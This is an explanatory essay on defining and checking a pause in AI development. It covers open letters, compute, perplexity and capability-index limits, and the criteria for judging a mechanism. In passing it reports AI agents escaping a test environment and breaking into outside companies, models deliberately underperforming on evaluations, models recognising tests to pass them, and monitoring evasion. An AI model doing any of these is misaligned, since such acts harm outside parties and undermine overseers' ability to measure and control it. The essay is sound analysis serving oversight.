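# Pausing AI development as an outcome: what would count as a pause and which mechanisms could produce one

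## What a pause is, and how it differs from a policy

A pause in AI development is a period in which nobody it covers builds AI above a stated level of capability. The phrase entered wide public debate with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. People have since used it for a six-month break in training, a permanent world treaty and a ban on new data centres. Supporters mostly want time for research on controlling AI systems or for laws and institutions to adapt. Opponents argue that a pause would delay medical and economic benefits, that rival countries might carry on, and that it would be difficult to check who has stopped. Much of this dispute is about particular laws and treaties. Whether a pause would be worthwhile is a separate question, and two people can agree on it while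 disagreeing about every proposed law.

### What goes into a more capable model

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well or succeeds at practice tasks such as repairing a program. A training run is the whole computation that produces one model. Inference is running the finished model, whether for customers or inside the company. Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which engineers often count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The campaign organisation PauseAI (2024) proposed a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, or ten million billion billion operations, for a training run.

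In 2023 compute was the usual stand-in for capability. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers agreed that the total computation in a training run was a good proxy for its power. The proxy becomes less accurate as researchers find methods that reach the same capability with fewer operations. Capability depends roughly on the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a run of 10^25 FLOP does what 8 × 10^25 would have done at the start. A fixed ceiling on training compute therefore only slows the rise in capability, unless someone keeps lowering the ceiling or also holds back the methods. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on a 2023 debate about pausing, argues that if methods and chips both keep improving, somebody will eventually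 be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop.

Better methods come largely from experiments, which also use compute. A company trains many small models to test ideas, and it runs existing models to generate data for new ones. Research compute is all the compute a company uses to improve its AI, and the final training run is only part of it. AI now does much of the labour as well. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. A company's internal use of its models therefore helps it develop better methods, so using a model is no longer clearly distinct from developing one.

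A law or agreement could restrict any of these inputs: chips, data centres, the size of training runs, the research compute behind them, the publication of methods, or money. It could also restrict release, which is the most visible target and the one most easily confused with development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that the company had waited six months after training GPT-4 before making it public (SiliconANGLE, 2023). During those months a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability yet reached, existed, but almost nobody outside the company could use it. In 2026, Anthropic withdrew its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). Customers lost access to models that Anthropic had already built, but the withdrawal is not evidence that development slowed.

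### End, outcome and mechanism

Suppose some governments fear that companies may soon have an AI that can do all the work of an AI research team, and that its successors might then improve faster than anyone can test them. The governments want to avoid a disaster with systems that nobody controls. One outcome they could aim for is a pause, in which no company at the frontier builds such an AI for two years. A weaker outcome is a slowdown, also called pacing, in which the AI still arrives, but in 2030, say, instead of 2028. The mechanism that produces either outcome could be a licence for large training runs, a cap on research compute, a tax steep enough to deter companies, or a pact among them. A moratorium, a rule that forbids an activity for a time, is also a mechanism.

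A pause can fail because the mechanism doesn't produce the outcome or because the outcome doesn't serve its end. Suppose the governments choose the licence. The mechanism fails if a company reaches the forbidden capability with a run just small enough not to need one. The outcome fails to serve its end if everyone complies for two years but safety researchers learn little because they needed the more advanced model to study. Critics often make both kinds of objection together. Nora Belrose, whose case against a pause *Pause For Thought* quotes at length, predicted that laboratories would train on hardware in countries outside the agreement and exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Those predictions count against certain mechanisms and are reasons to look for a better rule. Belrose also held that researchers need advanced models to experiment on, and if that is right, it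 counts against pausing early by any mechanism.

A policy can also be followed exactly and change nothing. If the governments banned the automated research team for six months when every company was still a year away from starting the necessary training run, the companies could all obey, spend the six months on experiments, data and new chips, and still start the run on the day they had planned. OpenAI's position in 2023 was close to this. Three weeks after the open letter called for a six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", Gizmodo reported. Altman spoke only for OpenAI, and a rival halfway through a larger run would have had to stop it. But *Pause For Thought* gives the same reason for thinking a six-month pause useless: most people expected the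 companies to need longer than that for preparatory work alone.

Conversely, a pause can happen without a policy. Training runs could become so expensive that no company can raise the money for the next one, and all of them live by selling the models they already have. While that lasted, nobody would build the automated research team, even though no parliament had voted for a pause and no company had promised one. This de facto moratorium would meet the definition of a pause, but it would be fragile, because a cheaper method or a bolder investor could end it at any time. Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who is president of the Future of Life Institute, has described a case in between. He told The Guardian that models more powerful than the present ones should wait until they can meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards "will naturally cause the pause", as quoted by The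 Decoder. Such a rule would require models to be safe, and a pause would follow only if developers could not yet meet the standards.

### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter of 22 March 2023 called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If the companies did not act quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols, which would be independently audited. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

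The letter specified most of an outcome: an activity, a level, a length of time and a rough description of who must take part. The level was the weakest part, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". A few days later, the institute said that a pause could, for example, apply to training runs above some threshold of compute, but it named no number. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". The duration was awkward too because, as the institute acknowledged, the regulators, audits and other institutions it wanted would take longer than six months to set up.

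The pause never happened, as the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its newsletter in September 2023, adding that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) agreed that the organisers had failed to get a pause, but credited them with making it normal to voice deep fears about AI. Tegmark considered the letter a success for similar reasons. The letter may well have changed public opinion in this way, but the signatories had asked for a different outcome.

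*Pause For Thought* describes a debate held in the same month among people who nearly all thought advanced AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant. The organisers found nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter. Some wanted to save the pause until just before AI becomes dangerous, some wanted one that lasted until a regulator was in place, some wanted a total stop, and some wanted no pause at all. The essay's explanation is that the letter was a compromise between different positions, and people signed it to support one of them. The tens of thousands of signatures were therefore weak evidence that people agreed on any one outcome.

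### The employees' letter of 2026

The question returned in the summer of 2026, partly because OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Later that July, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The page listed 1,171 names in its first days, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, later counted more than 1,300.

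The signatories wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They said competitive pressure keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but named no capability level, date or duration. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination, not to change the present pace. In terms of the three levels, the 2026 signatories asked for mechanisms and left the outcome open, whereas those of 2023 asked for an outcome with hardly any mechanism.

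That openness helped to gather signatures, but it has a drawback. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another AI company, valued the statement for establishing common knowledge that coordination might be needed. IFP, which thinks the risks are serious enough to justify preparation, calls the term "pacing" vague and offers its own version, in which government would specify which automated research activities carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift compute and staff towards inference, new applications and safety research. IFP adds that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

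A slowdown is measured against a forecast of what would otherwise have happened, so AI capability can accelerate during one. If automation would have made progress ten times as fast as it is now, and an arrangement holds it to three times, the arrangement has slowed progress even though it is faster than before. A voter who supported "slowing AI" might still feel cheated, and a rule requiring progress to be "slower than now" would be much stricter.

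### A lasting moratorium and the many ways of slowing

Some participants in the debate would like to stop using the word "pause" because it covers two different efforts. In one, the great powers decide that nobody may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and they set up an institution to maintain the ban. In the other, states or companies use whatever means they have to gain time. The two efforts differ in almost all their requirements.

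| | Lasting worldwide moratorium | Slowing |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The major powers | Nobody, to begin with; one leading state or company can act |
| Enforcement | Strict, perhaps with the threat of force behind it | Ordinary regulation may be enough |
| Motive | States see AGI itself as a threat to their existence | Worries about cybersecurity, fairness or cost will do |
| Precedent | Unrealised plans for international control of nuclear weapons | Restrictions on nuclear energy, human cloning and biological weapons |
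| New technology | The rules must keep up with every new way of building AI | The rules can target AI as companies build it now |
| Gaps | Over the long run they are fatal | Each measure adds some delay even if others fail |
| Verification | May need techniques that do not exist yet | Existing techniques can serve |

Confusing a pause with a policy leads to two mistakes. Some people dismiss a modest measure because the whole world would never agree to it, even though it doesn't need worldwide agreement. Others assume that a good policy for slowing AI development will lead to a permanent ban on its own, but a permanent ban needs an institution that licensing rules and liability laws don't create.

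The left-hand column also raises an enforcement problem. *Pause For Thought* argues that regulators can plausibly control supercomputers for some years, but must then restrict increasingly ordinary computers or give up. Supporters of a long moratorium answer that monitoring will improve too, perhaps with the help of specialised AI, and that the ban can hold as long as monitoring improves faster than the methods for building AGI. It is harder to judge whether it will the further ahead one looks.

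Some halts don't fit neatly into either column. For example, a two-year halt that binds every frontier developer needs the wide participation of a moratorium but doesn't need to be permanent. Such a halt is easier to classify once its length and coverage are specified, which is one reason to start with the outcome.

### Whether to settle the outcome first

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic and writes in a personal capacity, argues for restraint before discussing how to achieve it. Carlsmith's umbrella term is "capability restraint", and the basic argument for it doesn't depend on any particular policy. Carlsmith argues that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and that the result could be catastrophic if the next generation comes before that work is done, so it is worth having the option to wait. Carlsmith then considers the forms restraint could take, from one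 company using its lead to do safety work to international agreements. Carlsmith thinks the case for idealised restraint is strong but is uncertain whether real versions are feasible.

When people argue about the mechanism before the outcome, a bad mechanism predictably discredits the outcome. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres. Leicht's *Press Play To Continue*, whose subtitle calls pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics", treats the bill as one version of a pause. Leicht may be right about the bill, but a ban on construction would not by itself stop anyone from training models in existing data centres. Rejecting the ban doesn't settle whether halting frontier development by other means would be worthwhile.

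The most direct objection comes from *What's in a Pause?* (2023) by David Manheim, who supports a moratorium but finds it "not particularly meaningful to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details". Manheim wants to know what a moratorium includes, when and how it would work, and which steps lead there. These details affect whether a pause is worth supporting. Manheim thought an immediate temporary pause would be impossible to monitor, and suspected that companies which promised one might "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". Manheim considered a voluntary six-month pause a distraction, though a useful one for public debate.

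A defender of outcomes can reply that Manheim's complaint is about policies. "No company at the frontier builds an automated research team before 2029" is specific enough to disagree with meaningfully, even without knowing who enforces it. Manheim's report after the 2023 debate, quoted in *Pause For Thought*, supports this reply. It describes the biggest surprise as how misleading the terms had been, and says many opponents were against something other than what supporters had in mind. Part of the objection survives, though. A pause that comes from rising costs and one that rests on surveillance of every data centre may prevent the same things from being built, but very few people would value them equally. Agreement that a pause is worth some sacrifice is therefore provisional, because the mechanism determines what people would have to give up.

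PauseAI raises a different, political difficulty. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes write that the group's goal is to prevent catastrophe, that a pause is "an instrument, not our end goal", and that they would back a better instrument if one appeared. But they also hold that a movement cannot rally behind a hedged portfolio of options and needs one clear, defensible demand. For PauseAI, that demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately under a binding treaty. They argue that politicians need more pressure from voters, and cite a member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with them and asked for more public support. On this view, the policy organisations that draft proposals should distinguish carefully between outcomes and mechanisms, while the movement builds the support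 needed to pass a proposal.

The division of labour is sensible, but a demand that includes a treaty commits supporters to one mechanism, and they may then treat the signing of a treaty as success, whatever it permits. A demand can be clear without naming a mechanism. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, for which the Future of Life Institute lists more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. That demand fits in one sentence and doesn't specify which laws would enforce the prohibition.

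A call for a pause can also stay in use after models have passed its original limit. PauseAI's October 2024 proposal set the limit at GPT-4 and applied it to models with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or capabilities expected to exceed GPT-4's. By the end of 2026, every leading company sells models well beyond that limit. Someone who wants to hold development at the 2024 limit and someone who wants to stop only the next generation can both call for a pause, but they want different outcomes.

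## Stating the outcome so that it can be checked

Two people who both call for a pause can find out whether they want the same thing by specifying six details: which quantity to limit, at what level or rate, for whom, whether unreleased models count, for how long, and what ends the restriction. If any of these is left unspecified, a company can comply with the pause as it interprets it while everyone else thinks it has cheated.

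The quantity is the hardest part to choose. Nobody can observe capability directly, so a proposal has to use something an auditor can measure, such as the number of operations in a training run or a score on a set of tests.

A fixed level is easier to check than a rate, because a single model above the level is enough to show a violation, while checking a rate requires a starting point and a series of measurements. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* reports Epoch's figure for the recent rise at the frontier as 16.6 points a year. "Half as fast" would mean 8.3 points a year, but an auditor who found a jump of six points in one spring couldn't tell whether a company had broken the limit or had only used up its allowance early. A schedule of levels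 avoids this problem. For example, it could allow no model above 180 before January 2028 and none above 188 before January 2029.

Coverage also matters for a limit on the rate of progress, because the frontier is set by whichever company is ahead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running series of posts, points out that OpenAI's scores on the index started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, whereas Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. A limit on the pace of the industry's best model would let a company that is behind double its own pace until it catches up, whereas a limit on each company separately would make the leader's advantage hard to challenge.

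Unreleased models matter because companies use them to do research. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that when Anthropic published a curve of measurements of its models in December 2026, the point at the far end was its most capable internal system, not a product. A limit on released models would not have covered that system. Whoever states the outcome also has to specify when a model begins to count. If only finished models count, a company can stop a training run the day before it is due to end and use the model it has.

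If the pause ends on a condition such as "until safety research has caught up", rather than on a date that needs no judgement, there must be a test and somebody with the authority to say that the companies have met it.

### Three public statements

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists and the public are satisfied.

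*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines pacing as controlling when developers in some jurisdiction, either one country or the whole world, build AIs that exceed a stated level of capability. The definition leaves details such as the jurisdiction and the capability level to be specified.

The newest of the three is OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, signed on 30 November 2026. They want frontier companies to agree on limits to superintelligence's capabilities relative to people's. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grows and as people become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how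 much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly well-intentioned AI could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

| | Statement on Superintelligence | AI Futures Project | Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | AI's ability compared with all humans | Capability | AI's ability compared with people's |
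| Level or rate | Significantly better at nearly everything | Left blank | For the companies to agree; loosens over time |
| For whom | Everybody | Developers in a given jurisdiction | Frontier companies |
| Unreleased models | Covered, since the ban is on development | Covered | Covered by implication |
| How long | No date | Left blank | No date |
| What ends it | Scientific consensus and public support | Left blank | Adequate safeguards, one step at a time |
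| Mechanism named | A prohibition | None | An agreement among companies |

Only the AI Futures Project's definition describes an outcome and nothing else, but it leaves too many blanks to be a demand yet. The group's more specific proposal also separates the outcome from the means of enforcing it. In its simplest form, the outcome is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, including internal ones. One of several ways to enforce the halt, the group suggests, is to make companies use all their compute to serve customers.

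"Prohibition" names a mechanism, but without that word the proposal still describes an outcome, in which nobody builds superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. That outcome is hard to check because an auditor would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had finished building it. Until then, a company could train ever more capable models and truthfully say that it was complying.

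Altman and Brockman also name a mechanism, an agreement among companies. The outcome it specifies is that AI never exceeds human ability by more than the current allowance. To check that, an auditor must know how human ability is defined, including whether it covers what a person can do with AI tools. If it does, every improvement in AI also raises the limit on AI.

### Operations and test scores

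Compute is the easiest measure to check, but it is a poor guide to capability. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, includes Anthropic's disclosure that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far fewer. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Faisal notes that outsiders had assumed much larger training runs. A ceiling of 10^26 FLOP per run would not have stopped any of the models trained below that level.

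A combined score such as the ECI is closer to what people care about. To compute it, Epoch AI jointly estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, so that the gap between them predicts the model's score on that benchmark. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, where GPT-5 scores 150. The scale has no natural zero or ceiling, and a five-point difference doesn't translate directly into what a model can do.

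The scores also have a margin of error. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.2 Pro, from December 2025, a score of 155.07, with a range of about 153 to 157. If a treaty had set the limit at 155, an auditor could not have determined whether that model exceeded it. The treaty would have to specify whether the limit applies to the central estimate or the lower end of the range, and which version of the index to use. Anthropic computes its own version, which gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 149, while Epoch gives it 147.06.

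A company could also make its model do badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. The group would also weight the index towards dangerous skills, above all the automation of AI research. The evaluation organisation METR found that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that many benchmarks have become obsolete, while a much older measure has held up remarkably well.

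### Perplexity

That older measure is how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, roughly words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, engineers take a passage it has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

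log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose the passage has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The log-perplexity is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, so the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a guess among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower values. One that gave the same tokens 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a log-perplexity of 0.92 and a perplexity of about 2.5. Engineers also call log-perplexity the cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss when they measure it after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text.

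OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* a week before Altman and Brockman's statement. Pachocki argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to compress data. Prediction and compression are equivalent, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gave it a higher probability. In the example, the three tokens would take one, two and three bits. Pachocki wants developers to compare their losses and adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

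Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, even though they show competitors where the company stands. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that, on OpenAI's current test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68. This range is a forecast, though it looks like a natural place for a limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on this scale, in a comment included in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A limit of 0.70 would therefore specify the loss precisely but leave unclear which capabilities it would prevent.

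METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates how fast the loss is falling from OpenAI's results for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen portion of the company's own code. It fits two straight lines to the results for the released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken OpenAI nearly three years at the old rate and would take less than five months at the new one.

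The steeper decline in loss may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. OpenAI's chart fits this explanation, since Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the chart's shape is partly an artefact of measurement. With 13 models from one company and only a few months of steep decline, it is too early to tell whether OpenAI was catching up or whether progress has accelerated lastingly.

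A limit written as a rate still needs a baseline. "Half the present rate" would allow a fall of 0.078 a year, which is much slower than in the rest of 2026 but three and a half times the pace of 2022 to 2025.

### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed shared measurements and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

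Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards it for succeeding at tasks such as programming. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. GPT-4.5 reached a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. The figures in Faisal imply that a limit of 0.89 would have made GPT-4.5 illegal while allowing the more capable o3. A low loss shows that a model has at least a certain level of capability, but models with a higher loss may reach that level too.

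Ivanov measured this gap for models whose parameters anyone can download, by fitting the ECI scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 as a function of log-perplexity and release date. At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the rise at the frontier of downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity alone would at most halve the speed of progress, which would be a slowdown and not a pause. The leading companies' models may well differ from these 19, and under a cap the companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning than anyone did in the period Ivanov studied.

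Kaplan also thinks a company could easily make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the passage makes the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but they would have more trouble with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because it might have good reasons to do either.

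Kaplan's third worry is that if a limit applies only to pretraining, companies will do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give a model aims its developers didn't intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity could slow progress but still make each new model more dangerous.

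Pachocki concedes in the original proposal that comparing companies is difficult, that loss is detached from practical tests, that it misses advances outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set. They support even a simple perplexity limit as a first standard that others could improve, though they would prefer one that also restrained the development of new methods. They note that Pachocki doesn't say who would adjudicate.

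Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three: a score for the finished model such as the ECI, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the numbers. Several measures are harder to cheat than one, but they can disagree, so someone must decide in advance whether a company has to stop when its model is within the limit for loss but exceeds the limit for evading monitoring.

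### Estimated risk

All these measures are proxies for danger, so some people would prefer to limit the danger directly. The AI Futures Project suggests a rule such as "less than 1% existential risk per month", with the risk calculated as a weighted average of estimates from several independent assessors inside each company. Under this rule, a company that found a safer way to work could go faster, which no limit on capability allows.

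An auditor can confirm that the assessors' average estimate was 0.8%, but can't confirm that this was the actual risk. Suppose three equally weighted assessors estimate 0.2%, 0.5% and 2.6%. The average is 1.1%, so the company must stop. If the highest estimate had been 2%, the average would have been 0.9% and the company could have continued. There is no record of past catastrophes that could show which of the three assessors is well calibrated. The group itself warns that companies would press the assessors to find little risk, and that a hostile government could misuse such a subjective measure.

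### Rewriting "pause AI until it is safe"

As a slogan, "pause AI until it is safe" leaves all six blanks open except the last, and fills that one with a word that people understand in different ways. An outside auditor could work with something like this:

> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2028, no company on the attached list has an AI model, released or unreleased, finished or still in training, whose central score on version 1 of the agreed index is more than three points above the best score of any listed company's model on 1 January 2027. The period ends early if monitoring systems at every listed company catch at least 99% of planted sabotage attempts in the agreed trial.

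The auditor would ask each company for a record of its training runs, test the models, and give them extra training to reveal any hidden abilities. One model scoring four points above the starting score would prove the statement false. Proving it true is harder, because the auditor also needs good reason to believe that no company has an undeclared model. The statement doesn't mention a law, tax or treaty. Governments could use any of these to make it true, and it would also be true if the companies ran out of money.

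Each choice for filling in the blanks has a drawback. The three points allow for the uncertainty in the scores, which is about two points either way, but at the recent pace of 16.6 points a year they amount to two months of progress. A company that isn't on the list can overtake all those that are. The index measures how good a model is, not how many copies a company runs. If engineers make a model ten times as fast and run ten times as many copies, the company has a hundred times as much automated research labor at the same score.

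The word "safe" loses the most meaning. It now means only passing one kind of trial. That trial doesn't test whether a model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and a model might pass it by recognising that it is in a trial. The early-ending clause doesn't help people who wanted the time for new laws or to prepare for mass unemployment. The end date also weakens the condition, because companies may go ahead on 1 January 2029 even if their monitors catch only 60% of the sabotage. Without the date, the pause would last until a system passed the trial, but it would become a permanent ban if no system ever could.

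A proposal can keep the slogan as its stated purpose and use the precise version as the test, with a procedure for revising the test when it no longer matches the purpose. The people who control that procedure can also use it to relax the limit without anyone breaking it, so the proposal has to identify them and specify how many must agree to a revision.

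## Criteria for judging a mechanism

People who agree on an outcome still have to choose among the laws, taxes and agreements that could produce it. No mechanism does well in every respect, so it helps to ask the same questions about each.

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Useful time | How much time does it add at the levels of capability where preparation is worth most? |
| Overhang | How far could capability jump if the restriction ended or somebody broke it? |
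| Fit | Does it restrict the activity that causes the harm, and little else? |
| Ease of checking | Could an outsider who distrusts the developer confirm that it complies? |
| Relative position | Does it hold back careful developers more than careless ones? |
| Adjustability | Can somebody tighten or loosen it as evidence arrives? |
| Lost benefits | What do people go without, and for how long? |
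| Openness to abuse | What else could a government do with the powers it requires? |
| Feasibility | Could it become law, survive in court and stay in force? |

### Useful time

A year of delay is worth more at some levels of capability than at others. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Slowing AI* (2023) explains that time is worth most shortly before dangerous models arrive, because safety researchers then have more powerful models to work with and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like, and governments are more aware of the risk. The blog essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* calls this range of capability a critical window. Different risks can have different windows. For mass unemployment, the window might open when the first jobs disappear, because political support for compensation would then be strongest.

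Useful time is time weighted by how much preparation is worth:

useful time = ∫ w(c(t)) dt

Here c(t) is the capability level at time t, and w(c) is the value of preparing at that level, from 0 for worthless to 1 for most valuable. In the simplest case, w is 1 inside the critical window and 0 outside it, and useful time is the time spent in the window.

Suppose capability is at 55 on some index and rises 10 points a year, and the window runs from 60 to 70. The table compares four restrictions with doing nothing. Times are in months from today.

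| Path | Enters window | Leaves window | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| Six-month freeze at 55, then catch-up at 20 points a year | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Six-month freeze at 55, no catch-up | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Six-month freeze at 65, then catch-up at 20 points a year | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| Half speed from 60 to 70 | 6 | 30 | 24 |

After the early freeze with catch-up, capability enters the window at 60 in month 9, rejoins its original path at 65 in month 12 and leaves the window on the original date. Because the freeze delays only the start of the window, people have nine months to prepare instead of twelve. Halving the speed inside the window gives them two years.

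The early freeze still does worse than doing nothing when the window has gradual edges, as real windows do. If time between capability levels 50 and 60 is worth a fifth as much as time in the window, doing nothing yields 1.1 useful years, the early freeze with catch-up yields 0.9, and half speed yields 2.1. When catch-up is complete before capability leaves the window, a freeze adds no time overall. It only moves time from higher capability levels to lower ones, which helps only if time at the lower levels is worth more.

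Nobody knows the shape of w, however, and people may not recognise a critical window even when they are in it. The value of time in that window also depends on how they use it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that lingering near dangerous capabilities gives thieves more time to steal models, so a slowdown without useful preparation could do net harm. Researchers may also run out of things to learn from current models and then need slightly better ones.

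AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a common objection to slowing, which is that developers should get as close to dangerous AI as they can and then stop to do safety work. The example seems to support this, but the plan requires everyone to recognise that point and stop there. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, takes nearly the opposite position in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small, and wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international deal. If negotiation is the most valuable preparation and takes years, w is already high and an early halt can be worth it. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* generally favours an adjustable slowdown, but accepts that a full pause could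 be right if danger arrives abruptly, if there are no good warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that only a complete stop provides enough time.

### Overhang

The early freeze does badly in the example only because capability catches up afterwards. While a rule limits training runs, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers keep improving methods. When the rule ends, the same money buys a larger run, each computing operation achieves more, and the prospect of a much better model attracts more money. Overhang is the capability that becomes reachable this way while nobody is allowed to use it.

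Even if the restriction never ends, better methods let more people afford to reach the forbidden level, and those who break the rule gain more by doing so. In a March 2026 essay on the main objections to restraint, Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half years. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months, which puts the first figure between 17 months and nearly four years.

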